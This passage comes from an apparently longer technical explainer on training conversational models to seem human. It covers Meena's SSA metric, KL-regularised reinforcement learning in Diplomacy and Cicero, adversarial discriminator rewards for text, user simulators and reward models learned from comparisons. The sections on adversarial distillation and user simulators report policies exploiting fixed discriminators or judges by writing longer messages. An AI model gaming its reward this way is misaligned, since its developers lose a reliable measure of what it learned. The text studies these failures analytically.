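To find out whether lower perplexity meant better conversation, Adiwardana and colleagues paid crowd workers to chat with different versions of the model and label each reply. The workers decided whether a reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis", but it would also fit many other remarks. The *sensibleness and specificity average*, or SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies labelled sensible and the percentage labelled specific. Specificity matters because a trivial program can often make sense. When one answered every question with "I don't know"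 and every statement with "ok", 70 per cent of its replies were judged sensible but none were specific, so its SSA was 35 per cent.

Each version of Meena took part in 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns. Perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variance in SSA among versions that differed in size, design and length of training. The best of these scored 72 per cent. Another version, with a filter for bad replies and a better-tuned method of choosing replies, scored 79 per cent. People scored 86 per cent, as 97 per cent of their replies made sense but only 75 per cent were specific. The older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot each scored 56 per cent.

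This was good evidence that better imitation made for better conversation, at least among similar models trained on the same data. Adiwardana and colleagues did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. The evaluation was also not a Turing test, because the workers knew they were talking to a chatbot and did not have to identify a human. In a separate check on fixed conversations, SSA agreed closely with how often workers called a reply "human-like", but that check covered only a few chatbots and one human sample.

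### What imitation leaves undone

Meena learned from a very large number of people, and its replies do not come from any one of them. Adiwardana and colleagues printed ten of its answers to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" In one, the speaker had moved to Hawaii a year earlier to study marine biology. Other answers described a speaker who was born in the desert and one who lived in California.

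A model's answers to a question may differ from sample to sample without revealing that it is a machine, since an interrogator sees only one of them. A perfect imitator would then stay consistent with that answer, because people who say they live in Hawaii rarely say two minutes later that they live in California. But Meena could use only the last seven turns, so in a 28-turn conversation, its earlier claims about itself would eventually be missing from its input.

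The most probable reply is not what a typical person would say either. When the researchers searched for the most probable answers to a question about the ocean, they mostly got variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." They got better results by drawing 20 replies at random and sending the most probable one.

Imitation also does not reward the model for passing as human. In the earlier example with two replies, interrogators accepted reply A 30 per cent of the time and reply B 60 per cent. If the people in the records used both equally often, the log loss is lowest when the model does the same. It then passes 45 per cent of the time, and the loss would rise if it used B more often. In a three-party test, a perfect imitator would be chosen as the human half the time. To do better, a machine must be more convincing than the average person, and imitation does not train it to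 be.

The loss also does not depend on how much harm an error does. If one model gives 1 per cent of its probability to a harmless misspelling that never occurs in the records, and another gives 1 per cent to an announcement that it is a computer program, the loss on human text rises by about 0.01 per reply for both. Only the announcement would be enough for an interrogator to identify the model as a machine.

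Finally, records of human conversation contain few examples of how to recover from a machine's typical mistakes. A model can learn from them how to apologise for a typing error, but people rarely have to explain why they have just contradicted their own life story or sent an incoherent message. DAgger could supply the missing examples, but it would require more human work. A reward for passing, whether from an interrogator or from a classifier that imitates one, could teach the model to avoid such mistakes.

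### Reinforcement learning close to human behaviour

Training with a reward can improve a policy learned by imitation, but it can also make the policy behave less like people. Researchers studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players move at once, and they can rarely win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players send no messages and have to cooperate through their moves alone.

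Self-play works much less well for learning to converse than for learning Go. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that players can cooperate by many conventions, and people use only a few of them. A program that learned to communicate by talking only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. An earlier program, DORA, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data but played badly with people in the full game.

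The solution was to reward the policy for good results and penalise it for moving away from an imitation policy *p*₀. The policy *p* maximises

E[*Q*(*a*)] − λ · KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward for action *a* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the values of *Q* are fixed, the best policy is

*p*(*a*) ∝ *p*₀(*a*) · exp( *Q*(*a*)/λ )

so the policy multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with its reward. The table applies this formula to the two replies, with rewards of 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B.

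| λ | Probability of B if people use it 50% of the time | Probability of B if people use it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 17% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At λ = 0.1, the policy chooses the better reply much more often than the alternative if people commonly use it, but uses it sparingly if people rarely do. At λ = 0.01, the reward far outweighs how often people use each reply. If the imitation policy gives an action zero probability, so does the trained policy for any λ above zero. RLHF uses a penalty of the same form.

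The programs became much stronger while staying close to human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added this kind of penalty to the search for good moves. In chess and Go, the resulting programs predicted human moves better than imitation alone and won more than 85 per cent of their games against the imitation policy. This is probably because people also try to win. An imitation policy that copies a strong player's usual moves can still blunder where that player would stop to calculate.

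Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used the penalty during reinforcement learning to train two versions of a program called Diplodocus. While planning, the program assumed that the other players followed the imitation policy to varying degrees, with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the opening turn, it chose its own moves using the lowest of these values.

Diplodocus was tested in 200 online games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and all players were anonymous. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which. Four programs played 50 games each. With seven players in a game, an equal share of the points would be about 14 per cent.

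| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Reward, with a stronger penalty | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Reward, with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The difference from BRBot was clearer in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent and BRBot scored 18 per cent. Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three picked one as the program they would most like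 to cooperate with.

The comparison with a program called DNVI is more relevant to conversation. DNVI also began from human imitation but had no penalty for leaving it. As training continued, its play drifted away from human play and it became worse at predicting human moves. Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty, improved its score while its predictions stayed accurate. Keeping the program's behaviour human therefore required the penalty as well as a start from imitation.

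### Cicero and negotiation in English

Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned to imitate almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. Imitation alone would have made it negotiate like an average player, with no plan of its own. The researchers therefore labelled each message with *intents*, the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient, and trained the model to write messages that fitted both the conversation and the intents.

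During a game, a separate planning system supplied the intents. It predicted what the other players would do and chose moves for Cicero, using policy and value networks trained by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. The language model wrote messages based on the plan, and several filters removed those that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

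Experts rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game situations. The simplest version was given only the conversation, the second was also given the game state, and the full version was given the intents as well.

| Version | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
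| With game state | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| With game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Cicero's share of high-quality messages rose by about 80 per cent, while its perplexity fell by only 4 per cent. Perplexity had been a good guide to quality for Meena, but for Cicero it hardly reflected an improvement that experts could easily see. This is probably because most tokens in a message are just as predictable without knowing the plan.

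Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league without being identified as a program. It sent 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

Results in the league measured how well Cicero played, not whether its partners took it for a person. Cicero's reward came from the game, which a program can score. Its language model learned to word messages by imitation, without any reward. Cicero shows that a policy can pursue a goal in conversation and still write messages people can work with. It leaves open where the reward would come from if the goal were to seem human.

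### Base models and assistants

Developers of commercial chatbots usually train a *base model* to imitate text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The further training is meant to produce a useful assistant, but it may also make the model write less like a person. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models with this training wrote less like people than base models did on some measures, though not all.

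*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the style of human and machine texts on six dimensions. A base version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 matched human style best overall. An older base model from OpenAI, davinci-002, also did very well, including on a dimension where most other models failed. The researchers suggest that davinci-002 benefited both from having no assistant training and from being the last of the models whose training data contained no text from earlier language models. The study therefore doesn't show that assistant training explains the whole difference.

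Comparing two versions of the same model gives a better idea of the effect of instruction tuning. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) includes such a comparison for conversational replies. The researchers measured how similar each reply was to an earlier utterance, in wording and in meaning. The table shows how much more similar the models' replies were than people's.

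| Model | Meaning: base | Meaning: assistant | Wording: base | Wording: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.024 | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.027 | 0.104 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0.045 |

All ten models stayed closer to the earlier utterance than people did. The gap between models and people in closeness of meaning was roughly two to four times as large for the assistants as for their base models. The gap in closeness of wording was smaller for the assistants in three pairs and larger in two. An interrogator might notice a partner who never wanders from the subject, but the study did not test this.

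Base models are not better copies of people in every respect. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on how characteristics are distributed in real populations. All of them did poorly, and each assistant did at least as well as its base model. The tests measured knowledge rather than style, but the results cast doubt on the idea that a base model contains an accurate sample of the population.

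Further training can also make an assistant sound more human. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several assistants retrained to reply more like people. Volunteers compared them with the official versions on 500 questions, and found the retrained Llama 3 more human-like 89.6 per cent of the time and the retrained Mistral Nemo 79.6 per cent. Most of the volunteers were high-school students, and their command of English varied. The study did not test how either model would do against a person. Its results suggest that an assistant's mechanical manner comes largely from what its developers trained it to do. A prompt that assigns the assistant a human persona may change that manner without retraining.

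## Using a human-or-machine classifier as the reward

A *discriminator* is a classifier trained to tell human output from machine output. It can judge a policy's replies in place of the interrogator, whose judgments are slow and expensive to collect. The only human contribution it needs is recorded conversation, which imitation learning needs anyway.

### Training two networks against each other

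Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method for images in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). One network, the *generator*, turned random numbers into images. The other, the discriminator, estimated the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training made the discriminator's estimates more accurate and changed the generator so that its images received higher estimates. Such a pair is called a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN.

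Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behaviour in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). Their discriminator compared an expert's actions with a policy's, and reinforcement learning trained the policy with the discriminator's scores as rewards. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the typical loop. Applied to conversation, it has four steps:

1. The policy writes replies to the opening parts of recorded conversations.
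2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these replies and the ones people really wrote, with the correct label for each.
3. The discriminator scores the policy's replies, and the scores become rewards.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the loop starts again with the changed policy.

Nobody has to define what makes a reply sound human. The policy also gets feedback on its own mistakes, as in DAgger, but people don't have to write new answers.

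### What a perfect discriminator would reward

Suppose that in some situation people send a certain reply with probability *h* and the machine sends it with probability *p*. If the training mixture contains equal numbers of human and machine replies, the discriminator's output *D* for this reply should maximise

*h* · log *D* + *p* · log(1 − *D*)

The derivative is *h*/*D* − *p*/(1 − *D*). Setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator

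*D* = *h*/(*h* + *p*)

Take a reply A that people send with probability 0.2 and the machine with probability 0.6. Then *D* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, because the machine wrote three out of every four copies of this reply in the mixture. The *log-odds* are

log [ *D*/(1 − *D*) ] = log(*h*/*p*) = log(1/3) ≈ −1.10

so a policy with log-odds as its reward would learn to send reply A less often. Suppose that the only alternative is reply B, which people send with probability 0.8 and the machine with probability 0.4. It has *D* = 0.67 and log-odds of +0.69.

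Researchers have turned *D* into a reward in several ways. All the formulas in the table rank B above A, but they differ in scale and in whether the reward can be negative.

| Reward | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| −log(1 − *D*) | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| log *D* | −1.39 | −0.41 |
| Log-odds | −1.10 | 0.69 |

Ho and Ermon's method uses −log(1 − *D*) as the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses *D* itself because it always lies between 0 and 1. Using the log-odds instead would give a reward with no lower limit, so a single reply that no person would send could produce a very large penalty and destabilise training.

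The log-odds do have a useful property, though. The machine's average reward is

Σ *p* · log(*h*/*p*) = −KL(*p* ‖ *h*)

A program cannot compute this divergence from recorded text alone, but a good discriminator estimates the ratio *h*/*p* from samples of human and machine replies. The average reward never exceeds zero, and it equals zero only if the machine sends every reply exactly as often as people do. In the example, the average is 0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ −0.38.

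A judge that knows *h* and *p* for every reply would answer "machine" for A and "human" for B, and would be right (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 70 per cent of the time. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent only when the two distributions match.

### Limited judges

Real discriminators have limited data and capacity, so a machine can fool them without matching people in every respect. Suppose a discriminator can see only whether a reply has more than ten words. If 30 per cent of human replies and 30 per cent of machine replies are that long, its best estimate is *D* = 0.5 for every reply, even if the machine writes gibberish. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) states more generally that the type of discriminator determines which differences can affect the reward.

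An interrogator in a Turing test is also limited, because someone meeting the machine for the first time doesn't know how often it sends each reply. The optimal discriminator depends on these frequencies, which it learns from thousands of samples. If a machine told every interrogator the same charming story about its childhood, a trained discriminator would easily catch it, but each interrogator would hear the story only once. Training against a discriminator therefore penalizes repetition more than the Turing test does. It can also penalize errors in meaning less, if the classifier cannot follow a conversation as well as a person can.

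A perfect discriminator would also penalise a policy for being more convincing than the average person, so the goal of training against it is no higher than perfect imitation.

### Why words require reinforcement learning

An image generator can learn from its discriminator without reinforcement learning. Pixel values are continuous, so one can calculate how the discriminator's output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The chain rule then gives how each of the generator's weights affects that output, and training adjusts the weights accordingly.

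Text cannot be changed in such small steps. A model computes continuous probabilities for the next word but then picks a single word, and no word lies halfway between "Lisbon" and "London". The discriminator's score therefore cannot be differentiated through this choice. REINFORCE does not need the derivative of the reward, so it can use the discriminator's score in place of the interrogator's verdict. However, this signal is much less informative, because a text generator receives only one number for a whole reply, while an image generator receives a direction of improvement for every pixel.

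### Adversarial training for dialogue in 2017

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) based their training directly on the Turing test, with a discriminator as the interrogator. Their policy took in the two preceding utterances and wrote a reply. They first trained it to imitate dialogue from film and television subtitles, and also pretrained the discriminator. They then alternated between training the two networks, with five discriminator updates for every policy update.

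Giving every word in a reply the same reward caused a credit assignment problem. If the machine answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", a low score for the whole reply makes all its words less likely, including "I", even though a person might have answered "I am John". Li and colleagues tried two ways to reward each word separately.

One way to estimate the value of an unfinished reply was to stop after each word, let the policy complete the reply five times, and average the discriminator's scores for the completions. A 20-word reply requires 100 completions, so the researchers had to spread the work over eight graphics processors. The other way was to train the discriminator on unfinished replies, which was faster but made the discriminator less accurate. Sampling completions gave better results when time allowed.

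Training with the discriminator's reward alone broke down after a few hours, even though the policy had started from imitation. Li and colleagues explain that if the policy gets worse, the discriminator identifies nearly all its replies as machine-generated. Every reply then scores badly, and the policy has almost no chance of finding a good one by random sampling. To prevent this, they mixed in ordinary imitation updates on human replies throughout training.

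To measure the results, they trained a separate classifier to tell human replies from machine replies. If it could not, it would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. They also measured how well a classifier could tell the machine's replies from randomly chosen human ones, since a reply that fits the conversation should look different from a random remark.

| Method | Evaluator wrong | Replies told apart from random ones |
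|---|---|---|
| Imitation, searching for the most probable reply | 3.7% | 94.2% |
| Imitation, sampling words at random | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Adversarial, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, one reward per word | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Adversarial training more than doubled the evaluator's error rate compared with searching for the most probable reply, but the evaluator still classified about 90 per cent of cases correctly. Random sampling produced a far higher error rate, although its replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. The evaluator evidently often failed to detect nonsense.

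Human judges gave more encouraging results. They preferred the adversarial model's single replies in 62 per cent of cases, and those of an earlier system that re-ranked candidate replies in 18 per cent. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72 and 10 per cent. The judges were choosing the better conversation, though, and did not have to say whether a person had written it. The experiment is good evidence that a discriminator can provide a useful reward for dialogue, but the system is still a long way from passing even an automated Turing test.

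### Why text GANs fell behind imitation

Researchers proposed many text GANs in 2017 and 2018, partly because they hoped that training a policy on its own output would reduce compounding error. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues found in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) that the reported improvements came largely from a loss of variety.

They compared the GANs with imitation models at different *temperatures*. Temperature α is a setting that changes a model's word probabilities without further training, replacing each probability *p* with a number proportional to *p*^(1/α). If a model is choosing between two words with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, α = 0.5 changes them to about 94 and 6 per cent. Low temperatures produce safer, more repetitive text, so a fair comparison has to measure both quality and variety.

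In one test, a fixed network had generated the training text, so the researchers could calculate the average log loss of each model's sentences under that network. Lower losses meant more plausible sentences. Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, and the imitation model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 reduced its score to 5.50, well below the GANs' scores. At a temperature near zero it scored 4.58, but it wrote the same sentence over and over. Quality scores alone were therefore weak evidence of which training method was better.

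Caccia and colleagues measured how much short word sequences in generated news text overlapped with real news and with the same model's other outputs. LeakGAN, one of the stronger GANs, scored 0.27 for overlap with real news and 0.51 for overlap with itself. An imitation model at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.32 and 0.41, so its output was both closer to real news and more varied. The researchers also tried 300 configurations of their own GAN, built from the best published techniques. The imitation model beat it at every level of variety, with one-sixth as many trials.

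The two-reply example shows how variety disappears. If the discriminator's scores stay fixed at 0.25 for A and 0.67 for B, the policy earns the most reward by always sending B. Even after the discriminator is retrained on this narrower policy, the average log-odds reward would be log 0.8, or about −0.22, up from the original −0.38. Reply A would now be a sure sign of a human, but a policy that never sends A would never receive the reward for it. In the GAN that Caccia and colleagues trained, variety dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

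Adversarial training is also unstable because each network trains against a moving target, and the policy learns little when the discriminator gives nearly all its replies the same low score. The best GANs that Caccia and colleagues trained first learned by imitation for a long time, then changed very slowly. They concluded that compounding error did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training.

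Later work narrowed the gap. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reported a model that was slightly more consistent across a whole text than one trained by imitation, but less consistent from word to word. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) returned to conversation, using a generator based on GPT-2. It sampled several replies to each context and subtracted their average score from each reply's score as a baseline, much as GRPO later did. But imitation was simpler and kept improving as models grew, and it remained the standard way to train language models.

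### Drawing, movement and recorded speech

Adversarial rewards had more success in tasks where agents could not easily learn by imitation. In 2018, Ganin and colleagues at DeepMind published SPIRAL, an agent that draws pictures by sending commands to a painting program. Its training data contained finished pictures but not the brush strokes that produced them, so the agent had no actions to imitate. Instead, a discriminator scored the agent's pictures by comparing them with real ones, and the agent used reinforcement learning to find strokes that raised the score. Derivatives could not pass through the painting program, just as they cannot pass through the choice of a word in text. SPIRAL learned to draw handwritten characters and rough portraits.

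Peng and colleagues used a similar reward for animated characters in *Adversarial Motion Priors* (2021). Motion-capture recordings show how a person's body moves but not which forces the muscles apply, so the discriminator took pairs of successive poses as input and classified whether the change between them resembled the recordings. A separate reward measured progress on a task, such as reaching a target and hitting it. A programmer could write this task reward, but a formula for natural movement would have been very hard to write, so the discriminator supplied the reward for moving like a person.

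Images that fool a discriminator may not fool people. Zhou and colleagues tested this with *HYPE* (2019), a standard procedure in which paid evaluators look at real and generated images and say which are real. With unlimited time, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time on the best generated faces, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nightingale and Farid tested faces from a newer GAN in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), and participants were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

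Speech has reached a similar point. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan et al., 2025) found that listeners judged computer-made copies of particular voices to be human about as often as real recordings. Generators have kept improving, so in 2026 a single portrait or a short voice clip probably gives most people little evidence of whether a machine made it. Longer videos and live spoken conversations offer more chances to notice a mistake.

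Most of this progress did not require reinforcement learning. Many image generators now use diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise from pictures. Speech systems often still use discriminators to improve the final sound, but sound waves are continuous, so derivatives can pass directly from the discriminator to the generator.

### The return of adversarial rewards for language models

In late 2025, several groups began to train large language models against discriminators again. Conditions had improved since 2017. The policies already wrote fluently, so even their first replies had some chance of fooling the discriminator, and the discriminator could also be a language model. GRPO had also made it easier to train with one score per response.

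In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used expert answers to train a model to reason, without a program to check its results. They first considered a critic that classifies a single answer as the expert's or the model's. As the model approaches the expert's level, the critic's classifications become random, which makes training unstable. They therefore gave the critic an expert answer and a model answer to the same question and had it pick the expert's. This is like moving from a two-party to a three-party Turing test.

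The critic could also declare a tie. In one tested setting, it received a reward of 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie. Guessing between two equally good answers would earn 0.5 on average, so declaring a tie was better unless a choice had more than a 55 per cent chance of being correct. The policy also received a fixed partial reward for a tie, instead of a noisy reward based on a random verdict. One language model played both roles, and the critic continued training on old answers to avoid forgetting earlier mistakes.

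The table compares the method with imitating the same expert answers and, where possible, with reinforcement learning from a program that checks the results. The Countdown task is to combine four numbers to make 24. For the poetry task, the table shows how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the expert's.

| Task and model size | Imitation | Adversarial reward | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
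| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | None available |

In mathematics, another method without a checking program reached 49.3 per cent, about 8 points below the adversarial reward. Removing the pairwise comparison from a smaller model reduced its accuracy from 41.3 to 36.9 per cent, and removing the store of old answers reduced it to 35.4 per cent. These are strong results for a reward based only on examples. The poetry result is weaker evidence about human taste because it depends on another model's judgement.

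Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used the method to copy a larger model, GPT-5-Chat, whose internal probabilities they could not see. In their *generative adversarial distillation*, a discriminator learns to score the larger model's response *y*\* above the student's response *y* by minimising

−log σ( *D*(*y*\*) − *D*(*y*) )

where σ is the sigmoid function and *D* can now be any number. The student receives *D*(*y*) as its reward. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after imitation and 52.1 after adversarial training. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. GPT-4o gave these scores, and the differences are small, but human judges also preferred the adversarially trained students to the imitators.

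The discriminator had to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 training steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating it, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the reward depends on which of the student's responses the discriminator trains on, and proposes keeping some comparisons in the training data permanently to steady the reward.

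Lack of variety also remained a problem. In a small artificial example by Chi and colleagues, the adversarial student concentrated on some of the teacher's possible outputs, while the imitator spread its probability over all of them. They regard this concentration as an advantage for copying a stronger model, but it could be a drawback for mimicking the whole range of human behaviour.

### Combining a discriminator with other rewards

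A discriminator can also keep a policy human-like while another reward improves its results. Damani and colleagues multiplied *D* by a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, so only correct outputs were rewarded, and more human-like ones received more. In a programming task, this raised the share of bugs fixed from 50 to 65 per cent, and the model made small changes like those human programmers make. Training on correctness alone gave about the same accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole functions. Training on the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy, so it was evidently much easier to learn to produce fixes that looked human than fixes that worked.

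The discriminator also helped keep the stories varied. The other reward for this task came from a language model that compared the policy's stories with human ones. When the policy was trained on that reward alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 per cent of human stories. The combined reward kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to the human one and raised the share of comparisons won against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent. A KL penalty towards the imitation policy was less effective. Damani and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty works token by token, while a discriminator can evaluate the whole text.

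Their results depended on the discriminator's input. When it received complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when the discriminator instead received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. The researchers say careful engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

Wiliński and colleagues gave their discriminator only eight features of each response, including length, topic and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used it to refine a model that had already learned by imitation. A judge model preferred the refined model to the original, pre-imitation model in 85.8 per cent of decided comparisons, up from 79.0 per cent with imitation alone. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for this test, so the result concerns resemblance to another language model rather than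 to humans.

The same study shows that a discriminator may be much better at detection than at choosing between candidates. For responses to children, the discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random model response 91 per cent of the time. But when it picked the best of 16 responses from one model, its choice beat a random alternative in only 62.7 per cent of decided comparisons. The 16 responses were often very similar, which probably explains part of the difference. The same difficulty affects policy gradients, which also have to learn from differences between responses by one policy.

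### Training models to write like human users

The 2026 work closest to the Turing test trains *user simulators*, models that play the human in a conversation with an AI assistant so that developers can test the assistant without recruiting people. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) started with a model that imitated real users, then rewarded it both for pursuing a given task and for fooling a discriminator.

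Their discriminator was a small, 395-million-parameter network that read only the user's messages. If it also read the assistant's messages, it could identify every simulated conversation from differences in the assistants' style. The discriminator counted a conversation as natural if *D* was above 0.5. When the researchers kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to get the full reward by writing longer messages and holding shorter conversations. They then retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, using both recent and older conversations.

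The finished simulator, UserLM-2.0, met both the task and naturalness standards in 46.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. On naturalness alone, it passed in 71.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 10.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger assistant that was only instructed to act as a user. The naturalness test was fairly lenient, because a conversation passed if any one of three classifiers rated it at least as likely to be human as not. These figures do not include human judgements.

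Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, did ask people. For the reward, they used an existing language model in place of a trained discriminator. It saw some of a user's earlier messages, the user's real reply and a simulated one, and gave a score *s* from 1 to 7 for how likely it was that the simulated reply was the real one. The reward was

( min(*s*, 5) − 1 ) / 6

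so scores above 5 earned nothing extra. In early experiments, the policy had learned to write replies that the judge rated as far more human than the real ones, and the researchers took this as a sign that it was exploiting the judge. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports the same problem in severe form with an existing model as the judge, and its developers decided to train their own.

The researchers then recruited 360 people, who saw the same kind of information and had to pick the reply the real user had written. Each figure in the table comes from 600 choices and has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points.

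| Training | Simulated reply chosen, chat | Simulated reply chosen, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as the real user | 57% | 50% |

In chat, people chose the policy trained with the Turing reward more often than the real user, and significantly more often than either alternative. On Reddit, it did better than imitation but no better than the policy rewarded for similarity. Wang and colleagues note that the Reddit comparisons were harder for people to judge. Reinforcement learning with a human-or-machine verdict as the reward can therefore produce replies that people cannot reliably tell from a human's. But imitation alone reached 49 per cent in chat, and participants judged one written reply at a time and could not ask questions.

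## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A discriminator learns from the known origin of each text, so it can penalise differences that no reader would notice. Learning a reward from human comparisons relies on people's opinions instead, and it did more than any other method to bring reinforcement learning to tasks without a computable reward. People compare two outputs and say which is better, a network learns to predict their answers, and its predictions become the reward. A LessWrong commenter sketched a similar scheme for music in 2016. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train language models for its customers.

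### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each output, but people are not very consistent when they give marks. They find it easier to say which of two outputs they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It gives each output *y* a score *r*(*y*) and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [ exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)) ] = σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) )

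where σ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the scores matters.

| Score difference | Share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

The *reward model* is a network that computes *r*. If a rater preferred output *w* to output *l*, the loss for that comparison is

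−log σ( *r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*) )

Chi and colleagues later trained their discriminator with the same loss, but always counted the larger model's response as the winner.

Suppose the network currently scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the next rater chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. Training raises the difference in proportion to 0.27 after a vote for A and lowers it in proportion to 0.73 after a vote for B. If 73 per cent of the votes go to A, these changes cancel out on average, so the scores settle where the predictions match the votes.

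Under the model, a single score per output is enough to explain every comparison. If A scores one point above B and B one point above C, then 88 per cent of raters should prefer A to C. But someone might prefer a joke to a plain answer, the plain answer to a long explanation, and the long explanation to the joke, and no set of scores can represent these preferences.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

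*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Deep reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score directly, so the researchers wanted to reduce the human work by several orders of magnitude.

Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and learned to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. A program showed a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person chose the better clip, declared a tie or said they could not compare the two. The reward model trained on these answers. It scored a clip by adding up the predicted rewards for each moment, so people could judge a whole clip without working out which movement made it better.

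The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They mostly asked people about pairs on which the models disagreed, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This kept the predicted probability of any answer below 95 per cent, which limited how much a single careless answer could distort the scores.

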